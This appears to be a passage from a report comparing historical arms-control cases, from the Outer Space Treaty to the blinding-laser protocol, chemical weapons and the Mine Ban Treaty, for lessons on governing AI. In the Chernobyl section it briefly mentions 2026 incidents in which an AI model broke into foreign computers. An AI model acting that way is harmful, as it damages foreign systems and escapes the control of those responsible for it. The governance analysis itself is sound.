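In July 1962 the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton bomb 400 kilometres above the Pacific. The explosion put out street lights in Hawaii, and the radiation it left behind crippled several satellites. By then both superpowers could launch heavy objects into orbit, and each feared that the other would station bombs there. They told the United Nations in 1963 that they would not, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 made that promise legally binding.

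The Outer Space Treaty bans states from putting nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit, on the Moon or elsewhere in space. It allows spy satellites, conventional weapons in orbit, and nuclear missiles that only pass through space on their way to a target. The superpowers could therefore keep the weapons they relied on. A bomb in orbit would have been a poor substitute for a missile in a silo, because it would have passed over its target only at certain times and been hard to repair.

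The Outer Space Treaty lets member states visit each other's bases on the Moon, but nobody inspects satellites before launch, so Washington and Moscow relied on their own radar and spies to check compliance. In the late 1960s the Soviet Union tested a missile that put a dummy warhead into orbit and brought it down before it had circled the Earth once. McNamara, the US defence secretary, said this did not break the treaty because the weapon never completed an orbit. The Soviet Union kept the system until 1983.

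The 1967 Outer Space Treaty bans nuclear weapons in orbit, and no state is known to have stationed one there. States may be more tempted to do so now than in 1967, because armies depend on satellites that such a weapon could destroy. In 2024 the United States said Russia was developing one. Russia denied it but vetoed a Security Council resolution that would have reaffirmed the ban.

### Germ weapons without inspectors

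The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 was early only in that armies did not routinely use germ weapons. Japan had spread plague in China during the Second World War, and several states had programmes. Britain had already proposed a treaty when President Nixon ended the American offensive programme in 1969. His advisers considered germs slow and unpredictable, and a country with nuclear weapons did not need them, but poorer countries might find them a cheap way to threaten a superpower.

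The Biological Weapons Convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of germs and toxins for hostile use, but allows work on vaccines and defences. The same fermentation tank can serve either purpose, so an outsider would have to know what its owners intended to tell whether it broke the ban. The convention provides no inspectors. A state that suspected another of a violation could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

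The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, partly through Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to make civilian medicines. Tens of thousands of people worked on the programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and some Western scientists believed them. It was mainly defectors, the first of them in 1989, who exposed the programme, and President Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992.

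Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, conclude that the lack of verification undermined the Biological Weapons Convention. Negotiators spent much of the 1990s on an inspection system, which the United States rejected in 2001, partly to protect companies' confidential information. Even if the convention had required inspections from the start, inspectors might have missed Biopreparat, the Soviet bioweapons programme, because it had a civilian cover. But the Soviet Union would have had to let them in or explain its refusal, which would have been difficult after the 1979 anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk.

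### Biologists restrict themselves

By 1973 biologists could join DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford University had planned to put genes from a monkey virus, which caused tumours in rodents, into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues were alarmed, and he postponed the experiment. In July 1974, although nobody had been hurt, Berg and ten others published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off the riskiest experiments until they understood the dangers.

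About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in February 1975 and replaced the pause with graded precautions. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and scientists would continue to put off the most dangerous ones. The following year the US National Institutes of Health turned these precautions into guidelines. A laboratory that broke them could lose its federal funding, but companies working with their own money were not bound. The institutes began relaxing the rules in 1979, as experiments showed less danger than people had feared.

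The scientists lost some months of work, and when their early rule proved too strict, it did not become entrenched. But they had unusual advantages, since few laboratories could do the experiments, the researchers knew each other, and most depended on public money. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) thinks the way governments and scientists handled genetic engineering might suit AI that is widely accessible but very dangerous. But AI companies would give up far more by pausing than a university laboratory did in 1974.

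The organisers also left biological weapons off the agenda. Soviet scientists attended the meeting while the Soviet weapons programme was starting to use the same techniques to make deadlier germs.

### How blinding lasers reached the agenda

Armies began using lasers in the mid-1960s to measure the distance to a target, and later to guide bombs. From the 1970s, American companies also worked on lasers to attack sensors and eyes (Peters 1996, *Blinding Laser Weapons*). The eye focuses the beam onto the retina, which the laser can destroy in a fraction of a second.

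Sweden first proposed a ban on blinding laser weapons in 1973, and for 20 years few governments cared. When Sweden and Switzerland raised the matter at a Red Cross conference in 1986, most delegates thought such weapons were science fiction, according to *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1996) by Doswald-Beck, a lawyer for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) who followed the whole process. The ICRC held four expert meetings between 1989 and 1991. It devoted one to comparing blindness with other war injuries, because opponents of a ban argued that being blinded was better than being killed.

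Lawyers also disagreed about whether laser weapons were already illegal. Sweden and India thought the general rule against unnecessary suffering covered them. American military lawyers thought armies could lawfully use lasers against people, according to a memorandum reproduced in the ICRC's *United States, Memorandum of Law*. Sweden concluded that a general principle was not enough for a new weapon. Countries now have the same disagreement in the talks on autonomous weapons, where the United States says existing law is sufficient.

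By January 1995, 25 countries supported a protocol and only the United States openly opposed one. That spring the Chinese company Norinco showed a "Portable Laser Disturber" at an arms fair and advertised in a leaflet that it could "injure or dizzy" an enemy's eyes. The US Army was meanwhile preparing to buy the Laser Countermeasure System, a rifle-mounted device that could burn a retina from about 900 metres. Doswald-Beck believes that these products helped the campaign, because officials could no longer tell themselves that the weapons were decades away or that only a few armies would have them. Like the Mythos tests in 2026, the products demonstrated a capability before it was known to have harmed anyone.

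Human Rights Watch published details of ten American laser programmes in May, and 51 members of Congress wrote to the defence secretary, William Perry, in July. The government approved a contract for the army's laser on 31 August, and Perry reversed American policy on blinding lasers the next day, according to Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons*. *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* (Arkin, 1995) quotes Jan Lodal, a senior Pentagon official, as saying that blinding made many people uncomfortable and that there were "no ascertainable military requirements" for it.

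### How rangefinders stayed legal

The laser rangefinder on the American M1 tank works at a wavelength that passes through the front of the eye and can damage the retina. A ban on every laser able to blind would have covered equipment that armies used daily, so delegates defined the prohibited weapons by their purpose. The protocol prohibits the use of laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, whether that is their only combat function or one of several.

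The second half of that definition came out of an argument over the word "specifically". The United States said it covered weapons for which blinding was just one function. France took it to mean "exclusively", and Britain would have preferred "primarily". On the French reading, a manufacturer could have escaped the ban by giving a blinding weapon a second function. The ICRC insisted that delegates write the American meaning into the text.

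Britain and the United States also worried that a soldier whose rangefinder accidentally blinded someone might face a war crimes charge. Germany answered that delegates should worry about the victims instead. Delegates eventually put the duty on states, which must take "all feasible precautions", including training, against permanent blindness. Some delegates said informally that these precautions could include eye-safe rangefinders, which a few armies were already introducing.

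| Laser | Position under the protocol |
|---|---|
| Rangefinder or target designator that accidentally blinds someone | Lawful, but states must take feasible precautions |
| Weapon designed to blind people permanently | Use and transfer banned |
| Weapon designed to attack both sensors and eyes | Use and transfer banned if it is meant to blind permanently |
| Laser used against a camera or electronic sight | Lawful, even if it incidentally blinds a bystander |
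| The same laser aimed at a soldier's binoculars | Disputed |
| Dazzler designed to blind temporarily | Lawful |
| Laser designed to kill | Not covered |

The protocol on blinding laser weapons exempts incidental blinding by lasers "used against optical equipment". This is a problem for binoculars, because a laser aimed at them leaves them undamaged and passes through, magnified, into the user's eyes. Campaigners said the exemption left the ban with little effect. But Doswald-Beck argues that such blinding would be deliberate, so it could not honestly be called incidental. Crootof (2015), in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, calls it "morally bizarre" that an army may use a laser to kill a soldier but not to blind one.

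The ban also depends partly on the state of medicine. The protocol defines permanent blindness as "irreversible and uncorrectable" loss of vision, and Just Security points out that treatments for blindness are improving. If doctors learned to repair burned retinas, the ban might no longer cover weapons that cause this injury.

Ten states wanted to ban production as well. Four states objected that this would need verification, which there was no time to negotiate, and the chairman agreed that inspections would have to be intrusive. Austria won a ban on transfers, but delegates ran out of time for its proposal that states consult each other about suspected problems. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) notes that the protocol has no inspections, declarations of stocks or penalties, and that states may still develop and store the weapons.

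### What stopped, and how far the ban has held

The Pentagon cancelled the army's rifle-mounted laser in October 1995, while delegates were still meeting in Vienna. Arkin reports that the programme was expected to cost $250 million. The programme was one of about a dozen American laser weapon projects and the first to reach full production. Norinco seems to have withdrawn its device from the market after making 22 and apparently selling several abroad, according to The National Interest's *China's Laser Guns*.

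In a November 1995 memo, a US Army lawyer argued that the ban covered only the mass blinding of soldiers, so an army could still blind them one at a time. Peters records that Defense Secretary Perry rejected this reading in May 1996. Because no international body existed to interpret the protocol, the US reading of it depended a good deal on who was defense secretary.

The protocol took effect in 1998, and 111 states had joined by March 2025, according to UNODA's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW*. Crootof wrote in 2015 that no party had violated it and that no state had used permanently blinding lasers in armed conflict. Scharre and Lamberth wrote in 2022 that it had worked "remarkably well".

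There have been some worrying incidents:

- In 1997 a Canadian helicopter pilot and an American naval officer apparently suffered lasting eye damage while photographing a Russian ship off the coast of Washington State. Nobody confirmed that the ship had a laser.
- In 2003 laser alarms went off in two American helicopters near the border between North and South Korea. Intelligence officials suspected a Norinco device, but nobody was hurt, and a US spokesman could not say who was responsible, according to Stars and Stripes' *U.S. says Apache copters were targeted by laser weapons near Korean DMZ*.
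- In 2018 two American pilots had minor eye injuries after lasers hit their plane in Djibouti. The Pentagon blamed personnel from a nearby Chinese base, which official Chinese media denied.
- In February 2023 a Chinese coast guard ship dazzled the crew of a Philippine vessel, as SeaLight's *Gray Zone Tactics Playbook Laser Dazzling* describes.
- In November 2025 Britain accused a Russian spy ship of directing lasers at its air force pilots, as reported in Reuters' *UK Says ‘Military Options Ready’ as Russian ship Uses Lasers* (2025).

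None of these is a proven case of a state using a banned weapon in war. The 1997 incident came before the protocol took effect, and the others may have involved dazzlers or rangefinders. Delegates in Vienna did not take up an Austrian proposal to apply the protocol in peacetime, so it might not cover incidents like these even if they blinded a pilot.

Dazzlers also make violations hard to recognise. Any laser that blinds someone temporarily at one distance will blind them permanently at a shorter one, as Doswald-Beck points out, so a state can call a weapon a dazzler and still be able to burn retinas with it. China's official military newspaper has described some of the army's equipment as "blinding laser weapons", which alarmed a US State Department official quoted by the Washington Free Beacon. Manufacturers, however, advertise such devices as causing only temporary blindness. The narrow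 ban seems to have held, but states still point lasers at people's eyes. American and British troops, for example, have used dazzlers to stop cars at checkpoints in Iraq and Afghanistan.

### Five limits compared

| Limit | Trigger | Scope | Checks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balloon declaration, 1899 | Fear of inaccurate bombing | Dropping explosives from the air, for five years | None | Lapsed; major powers refused to renew it, and bombing became routine |
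| Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | Nuclear tests in space and superpower rivalry | Weapons of mass destruction in orbit or on the Moon | Each state's own radar and intelligence; visits on the Moon | No known violation |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | American renunciation and a British proposal | Making or keeping germ weapons | None, apart from complaints to the Security Council | Large secret Soviet violation |
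| Asilomar, 1975 | Scientists' worries about a planned experiment | Risky recombinant DNA experiments | Colleagues, then funding agencies | Researchers mostly complied; rules later relaxed |
| Blinding laser protocol, 1995 | Weapons about to go on sale | Use and transfer of lasers designed to blind permanently | None | Two products withdrawn; no proven use in war |

People agreed on all five limits without a disaster to prompt them, which is evidence that governments can act before a catastrophe. The agreements that lasted left most of the technology unrestricted. Armies kept their missiles and rangefinders, and biologists went on to make insulin with recombinant DNA.

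Limits are easier to agree on for weapons that no country much wants, and people can credit a ban with restraint that would have happened anyway. Neither superpower needed bombs in orbit, for example. The great powers would not give up bombing once aircraft were useful, and the Soviet Union did not give up the germ weapons it wanted. This set of cases also leaves out early proposals that failed, and including them would make the record look worse.

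The protocol on blinding laser weapons is better evidence than the Outer Space Treaty that rules can limit a technology before it is widely used, because the US Army had signed a contract for a laser weapon and Norinco had one to sell. But the Pentagon gave up its weapon after deciding it had no real need for it, and dazzlers, which impair sight only temporarily, could serve much of the same purpose.

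Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* concedes that blinding lasers would not have transformed war, whereas autonomous weapons might, and concludes that this makes a ban more necessary. Crootof replies that armies will refuse a ban because of that same potential to transform war. Both could be right, since armies may refuse a ban that is badly needed.

Crootof's objection is strongest against a ban on all autonomous weapons. The ICRC's proposal is closer to the laser protocol. It would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people but only limit the rest, so armies could keep automatic missile defences, just as they kept laser rangefinders. But they would be giving up more than they did in 1995 if they came to think the banned weapons could win battles. There may also be less time to act, because some armies may already have used autonomous weapons against people,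 whereas the new lasers were only just going into production when delegates met in Vienna.

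## Technologies limited after they had done harm

The ban on blinding lasers is unusual because states agreed to it before anyone had fought a war with the weapon. Most rules on nuclear weapons, poison gas, reactor accidents and landmines came after people had died. The delay ranged from five months to several decades, and the negotiators nearly always had an older, weaker rule to work from.

### The plan to put the atom under world control

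The atomic bombs that the United States dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945 killed more than 100,000 people. By March 1946, a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal had proposed that America hand its atomic monopoly to an international authority. The authority would own every uranium and thorium mine in the world, run the dangerous plants and license the safe ones. It would also do its own research, because the committee thought an agency that only policed others would not know enough to recognise a new threat (Summerscales, 2026, *The Race to Nonproliferation*).

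Bernard Baruch presented the plan to the United Nations in June 1946 and added punishments that no state could veto. The United States would start destroying its bombs only once the controls were in place. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning the bomb first and setting up controls afterwards. Each government was asking the other to take the first risk. The Soviet Union could build a bomb in secret if America disarmed first, while letting inspectors in first would expose Soviet industry when America still had the only bombs.

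A UN commission approved Baruch's plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not work without Soviet consent, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

Better terms might not have saved the plan. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, a Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that his country wanted to pursue its own policies without outside interference. Summerscales is a little more sympathetic to the Soviets, who had shown cautious interest in the Acheson–Lilienthal version, and quotes that version's main author, Robert Oppenheimer, calling Baruch's plan "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement". But Soviet spies had already stolen much of the bomb's design, and Stalin had little reason to stop when he was so close to having one.

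*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Several treat these years as proof that a shocking new technology can briefly make radical plans respectable, though most such plans fail. One of the 43 works concludes that rivals will reject any plan that locks in one country's lead. This is a problem for MIRI's draft treaty because American companies are ahead, but the draft at least gives China an equal say, which Baruch never offered the Soviet Union.

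### From a weak agency to the Non-Proliferation Treaty

President Eisenhower proposed a more modest agency in 1953. By then prospectors had found so much uranium that nobody could hope to control the mines. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957 to promote civilian nuclear technology and to run "safeguards", the accounts, measurements and inspections meant to keep that technology out of weapons.

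David Fischer, who worked at the International Atomic Energy Agency from 1957, recalled that for several years it "had no safeguards and nothing to safeguard". According to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, the agency first applied safeguards to a Japanese research reactor in 1959, and its first inspection took place in Norway in 1962. These early safeguards covered only particular reactors and materials, usually because the country supplying them had insisted. A government that built its own reactor could keep it outside the safeguards.

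Meanwhile, diplomats were working on a broader rule. Ireland proposed a UN resolution against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1958, and in 1961 the General Assembly unanimously adopted a stronger Irish text that called for a treaty. According to the Wilson Center's *The Aiken Factor*, Ireland maintained throughout the treaty talks that its resolution had set the basic framework for them. The United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts in August 1967, and governments began signing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) on 1 July 1968.

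The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five countries keep nuclear weapons in return for a promise to pursue disarmament. The other members give up the right to acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency, and all members can share in civilian nuclear technology. The treaty took effect in 1970 and now has 191 parties.

According to the literature Hatz cites, the superpowers agreed in 1968, after failing in 1946, because by the 1960s each could destroy the other and neither wanted more countries to have the bomb. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had also badly frightened both. A new attack cannot explain the change, because no country had used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

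American intelligence once warned that as many as 15 countries had reasons to build nuclear weapons. Nine have them today. The National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008) notes that people still debate how much the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty limited the spread of these weapons. American alliances probably helped, because countries like Japan had less need for a bomb while the United States promised to defend them.

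### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq joined the NPT and let the IAEA inspect its nuclear sites. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that it had also been running a secret weapons programme, partly in buildings next to the ones they had been visiting, according to the *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*. For 20 years the agency had mostly checked that the material a country declared was still in place, so a government could pass every inspection while working on weapons elsewhere.

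The IAEA had focused on declared nuclear material largely out of habit. Its agreements with NPT members covered all their nuclear material, declared or not, and allowed special inspections elsewhere if a government's information was inadequate. Between 1991 and 1993 the IAEA's governing board confirmed, without a new treaty, that inspectors had to look for material that countries had not declared. In February 1993 the agency demanded access to two more sites in North Korea. North Korea refused, and within weeks the board reported it to the UN Security Council. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

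Inspectors also wanted broader powers for routine use, which did require a new agreement. Under the Additional Protocol of 1997, a country has to declare far more about its nuclear industry and research, and inspectors can visit many more places. The whole reform took more than five years, but the negotiation was short. *Creation of the Model Additional Protocol* (2010) attributes the short negotiation to the nearly complete draft that IAEA staff had ready when the talks began. This is good evidence for Wilkinson and colleagues' advice to write agreements in advance, although the staff only started their draft after the Iraqi programme came to light.

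Governments strengthened nuclear inspections because they had found out that the old ones didn't work in Iraq, even though nobody had died from an Iraqi nuclear weapon. Exposing a failure can sometimes lead to stronger controls without a disaster. Mayhew (2023) finds the same mixture of reacting to new threats and trying to get ahead of them across the history of safeguards.

The Additional Protocol is voluntary, and 138 states were applying it by December 2021, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Iran was not applying it in 2002, when an exiled opposition group exposed its secret nuclear work. The IAEA then investigated and reported Iran to the Security Council, which imposed sanctions. In a 2015 deal, Iran accepted tight limits and closer inspections in return for sanctions relief. The United States left the deal in 2018, although IAEA reports had found Iran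 in compliance, according to Wasil and colleagues. Iran later began to break the limits. The inspectors could report on Iran's compliance, but they could not make either government keep to the deal.

### Nuclear limits in 2026

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. Its inspections had stopped during the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023, so for three years the two countries promised to respect limits that neither could check by inspection. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that Russia had offered to keep to the limits informally for another year and that the United States never formally replied. President Trump said he wanted a better treaty, and Russia said it would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did.

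In May 2026 the five-yearly review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) ended without an agreed document for the third time in a row. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) identifies Iran as the main subject of disagreement. The United States insisted on a sentence stating that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear sites. The five recognised nuclear powers had disputes with one another but worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the text.

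The first draft had also referred to keeping nuclear weapons under human control, but later versions dropped the reference, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). A ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons is supposed to be one of the easier rules to agree on, yet the conference could not keep even a mention of the principle in a document that would have created no new legal duty. The treaty still binds its members, who will review it again in 2031.

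The rule against new nuclear states is still in force, but the limits on the two largest arsenals have ended. On 19 November the American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but their statement set out no steps towards limits, as the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) points out. China has just over 600 warheads while the other two have more than 5,000 each, so it has less reason to accept a ceiling, according to the Associated Press's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026).

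### Gas, before and after Ypres

Governments first tried to stop gas warfare in advance. At The Hague in 1899, most of the major powers agreed not to use projectiles whose "sole object" was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases. The United States declined to join.

On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops opened thousands of cylinders and let the wind carry about 150 tonnes of chlorine into the French lines. Because the troops had fired no projectiles, German officials could argue that the attack complied with the wording of the 1899 Hague declaration, which banned projectiles designed solely to spread poisonous gas. Both sides were soon firing gas shells anyway. By the end of the war, gas had injured more than a million people and killed around 90,000.

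The next ban, the Geneva Protocol of 1925, avoided the loophole by forbidding the use in war of "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases", however an army delivers them. It also covers germ weapons. Its drafters took most of the language on gas from the Treaty of Versailles, by way of a 1922 treaty that never took effect because France did not ratify it.

The protocol did not stop anyone from making or storing gas, and it had no inspectors. Many countries joined on the condition that they could still use gas against an enemy who used it first. The United States, which had pushed for the ban, did not ratify it until 1975.

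The 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of chemical weapons in war, had a mixed record. The European powers did not use gas on each other's armies in the Second World War, although they had large stocks of it. But Italy used it in Ethiopia and Japan used it in China, against opponents who could not retaliate with gas. In the 1980s Iraq used mustard gas and nerve agents against Iran for years, and in 1988 it killed thousands of Kurdish civilians in a gas attack on Halabja. UN investigators confirmed that Iraq had used gas against Iranian troops, but the Security Council imposed no penalty.

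### The Chemical Weapons Convention and Syria

Diplomats in Geneva began discussing a complete ban on chemical weapons in the late 1960s. From 1984 they worked from a "rolling text", the method the expert group on autonomous weapons uses now. The Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections in 1987, the Cold War ended, and coalition troops entered the 1991 Gulf War afraid of Iraqi gas. That May, President George H. W. Bush dropped America's demand to keep a small stockpile until every country able to make chemical weapons had joined. Governments signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993, and it took effect in 1997.

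The convention bans making and keeping chemical weapons as well as using them. Its inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), whose founders modelled it on the IAEA. They have three main powers:

- They watch countries destroy the weapons and factories they have declared.
- They visit ordinary chemical plants that handle substances on the convention's lists, to check that nobody is diverting them.
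- If one member accuses another of cheating, they can carry out a "challenge inspection" almost anywhere in the accused country, which gets as little as 12 hours' notice and has no right to refuse.

No member is known to have asked for a challenge inspection. Governments may worry about revealing their intelligence, looking foolish if the inspectors find nothing, or being inspected next. Outsiders can't tell how much the unused power deters violations.

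Eight countries declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and all of it has been destroyed. The United States destroyed the last of it in July 2023, 11 years after the convention's final deadline. Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan are the only countries outside the convention.

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in a suburb of Damascus and the United States threatened air strikes. It handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Investigators later found that its forces had since attacked civilians with chlorine and had used sarin again in 2017. Syria's declaration was also incomplete, much as Iraq's declarations to the IAEA had been.

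Russia used its veto in 2017 to end the joint UN investigation into who was responsible. The following year, the OPCW's members voted to let the organisation itself identify those responsible. They could do so because the convention allows a two-thirds majority to decide when consensus fails, whereas the CCW in practice requires consensus. In 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights. This did little to deter the Syrian government, and inspectors gained proper access only after rebels overthrew it in December 2024.

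### Five months after Chernobyl

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl exploded early on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government did not tell other countries for more than two days, by which time workers at a Swedish power station had detected fallout on a colleague's shoes. On 26 September governments adopted two conventions. One obliges a country to notify others promptly of an accident whose radiation could harm them, and the other sets out how countries ask for help and give it. The first was in force by the end of October.

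They could move this fast because the IAEA had already published guidelines on both subjects in 1984 and 1985, after the accident at Three Mile Island. Governments had been unwilling to make the guidelines binding at the time, but in the summer of 1986 experts turned much of them into treaty language in four weeks.

The two conventions also required very little of governments. Neither required them to make reactors safer, and neither would have prevented the explosion. Countries did not adopt a treaty on the safety of the plants themselves until 1994, and it relies on them to review each other's reports. Nobody inspects a country to see whether it is hiding an accident. In 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium that scientists traced to the southern Urals, but Russia denied any accident there.

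An equivalent for AI would be a duty to tell other governments quickly about serious incidents, such as a model breaking into foreign computers. The channel the United States and China announced in September 2026 could be the basis for one. But Sweden detected the radiation from Chernobyl with its own instruments, whereas the public and most governments learned of the 2026 break-ins from the organisations that caused them.

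### Landmines and the states that left

Armies laid mines by the tens of millions in the Second World War, and mines from later wars went on killing farmers and children long after the fighting ended. A 1980 protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) restricted their use. It required armies to record where they laid certain minefields, for example, but it did not apply to civil wars, where much of the harm occurred. States strengthened the protocol in 1996, but charities and mine-clearance groups, which had been campaigning for a complete ban for four years, thought the new version far too weak.

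That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited every willing government to come back in 14 months and sign a ban. Austria supplied a draft. The talks took place outside the CCW and allowed decisions by a two-thirds majority, so the United States could not block the text when it failed to win exceptions. In December 1997, 122 states signed the treaty in Ottawa. The United States, Russia and China have never joined.

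The Ottawa treaty bans the use, production, storage and transfer of anti-personnel mines, which it defines as those designed to explode from "the presence, proximity or contact of a person". The International Committee of the Red Cross proposes almost the same wording for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The treaty's members have destroyed more than 55 million stored mines. The AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* notes that the treaty has no routine inspections but requires states to report on the destruction of their stocks. Campaigners publish a yearly survey of compliance.

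No state had left the Mine Ban Treaty until 2025, when Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, decided that they might need mines to slow an invasion. Each had to give only six months' notice, and their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. A country at war cannot leave until the war is over, so Ukraine instead announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, a step that several members say the treaty does not allow.

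About 160 states remain in the treaty. The five that left had followed its rules, and they withdrew openly when they thought their safety was at stake. They faced an opponent that had never accepted the ban. Critics expect careful countries to be in the same position if Russia stays out of a treaty on autonomous weapons.

### Disasters and earlier rules

The table shows how many years passed from the first serious harm to when states adopted or signed a binding rule, and from then until there were checks that could detect violations. The starting date for landmines is approximate because the harm built up over several wars.

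| Harm | Binding rule | Delay | Effective checks | Further delay | Earlier groundwork |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bombing, 1945 | NPT, 1968 | 23 years | Additional Protocol, 1997, where states accept it | 29 years | The IAEA and the Irish resolutions |
| Gas attacks, 1915 | Ban on use, 1925 | 10 years | OPCW inspections, 1997 | 72 years | The 1899 declaration, Versailles and the 1922 treaty |
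| Gas attacks, 1915 | Ban on possession, 1993 | 78 years | OPCW inspections, 1997 | 4 years | The Geneva Protocol and the IAEA's example |
| Chernobyl, April 1986 | Accident conventions, September 1986 | 5 months | None | – | IAEA guidelines of 1984 and 1985 |
| Landmines, by 1945 | Restrictions, 1980; ban, 1997 | About 35 and 52 years | Reports only | – | The CCW protocol, for the ban |

People often say that lasting rules on dangerous technology need a disaster first. Chernobyl is the strongest example. Governments that had refused to make guidelines on nuclear accidents binding in 1985 did so a year later, after the disaster, when little else had changed. The history of poison gas also offers some support. The horror of the trenches made the 1925 ban possible and probably helped it last, and Iraq's attacks in the 1980s made it hard to argue that the ban was enough.

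Hiroshima counts against the claim that disasters lead to binding rules. It was among the most shocking events of the century, but the serious plan it produced within a year failed. The treaty that did last came 23 years later, when the superpowers' interests had changed. The landmine treaty was a response to a great many deaths rather than to a single disaster, and the bans on blinding lasers and on nuclear weapons in orbit were agreed without one. Because this section covers only technologies that had already done harm, a disaster will always seem to come first in its examples.

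Earlier, weaker rules appear more consistently. In every row of the table, the negotiators had something to build on, even if it had failed. They took wording from it in 1925, an existing agency in 1968, and a model for inspections in 1993. In 1997, the existing forum was so disappointing that campaigners could persuade governments to leave it. Scharre and Lamberth report Rebecca Crootof's similar finding that an existing rule on a weapon can make a later one more likely to succeed, unless the weapon has become more useful in the meantime.

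This pattern could also mislead, because governments pass so many weak resolutions that a researcher can find one behind almost any treaty, and many of them lead nowhere. The 1899 declaration on bombing from balloons came from the same conference as the one on gas, but it never led to a lasting ban on air attack. A weak rule may even delay a better one by letting governments say they have dealt with the problem. Governments agreed to ban possession of poison gas only 68 years after the Geneva Protocol banned its use in war.

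Still, a modest text seems more useful than its critics think. If the CCW's experts produce only voluntary rules on autonomous weapons in 2028, those rules could supply the definitions for a treaty that states write in a hurry after something goes badly wrong. That would do little for anyone harmed before the treaty, and it would not help after a disaster that left nobody able to negotiate.

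## Why some limits hold and others fail

Before the Second World War, governments tried to limit both the use of poison gas and the bombing of cities. During the war, European armies didn't use gas on each other, but they bombed each other's cities for years. Scharre and Lamberth studied such attempts, from ancient India to the present, to find out why some worked. They count a limit as a success if it restrains what states build, deploy or use. They argue that success depends on whether states want the limit and can keep it.

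### Wanting a limit and being able to keep it

States weigh a weapon's military value against its "horribleness", which includes the injuries it causes, the danger to civilians and the risk of setting off a war. Military value usually counts for more. Nuclear weapons are far more horrible than gas, but the states that have them keep them because no other weapon can do the same job. Gas has some military value because it forces the enemy to fight in masks, which make it hard to see, breathe and shoot. Most armies have decided that this advantage is not worth the suffering, or the risk that the enemy will use gas in return.

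Four conditions make a limit easier to keep:

- Everyone knows where the line is. "No gas" is much simpler than "some gas, in some places".
- Armies can obey the rule and still fight.
- Each side can see whether the other is obeying, through inspectors or its own satellites and spies.
- Few states have to agree. American and Soviet limits on missile defences and medium-range missiles collapsed partly because of worries about other countries' missiles.

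The rules on bombing drew no clear line between permitted and forbidden attacks. Early in the war, Britain and Germany both tried to restrict their attacks on each other to military targets. On 24 August 1940, some German bombers got lost at night and hit central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, Germany launched the Blitz, and each side believed it was retaliating. A lost bomber crew could not have released gas over London, because both governments kept it in storage under central control.

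Scharre and Lamberth also find that an agreement's legal status has had little or no bearing on its success. States at war have broken binding treaties, while the United States and the Soviet Union both refrained from deploying neutron bombs without any agreement. Fear of retaliation restrained states more than the law did. This weakens the case for prioritizing a legally binding instrument, though Scharre and Lamberth think formal agreements help by making clear what each side expects. On this view, the content of a CCW text on autonomous weapons matters more than whether states call it a protocol.

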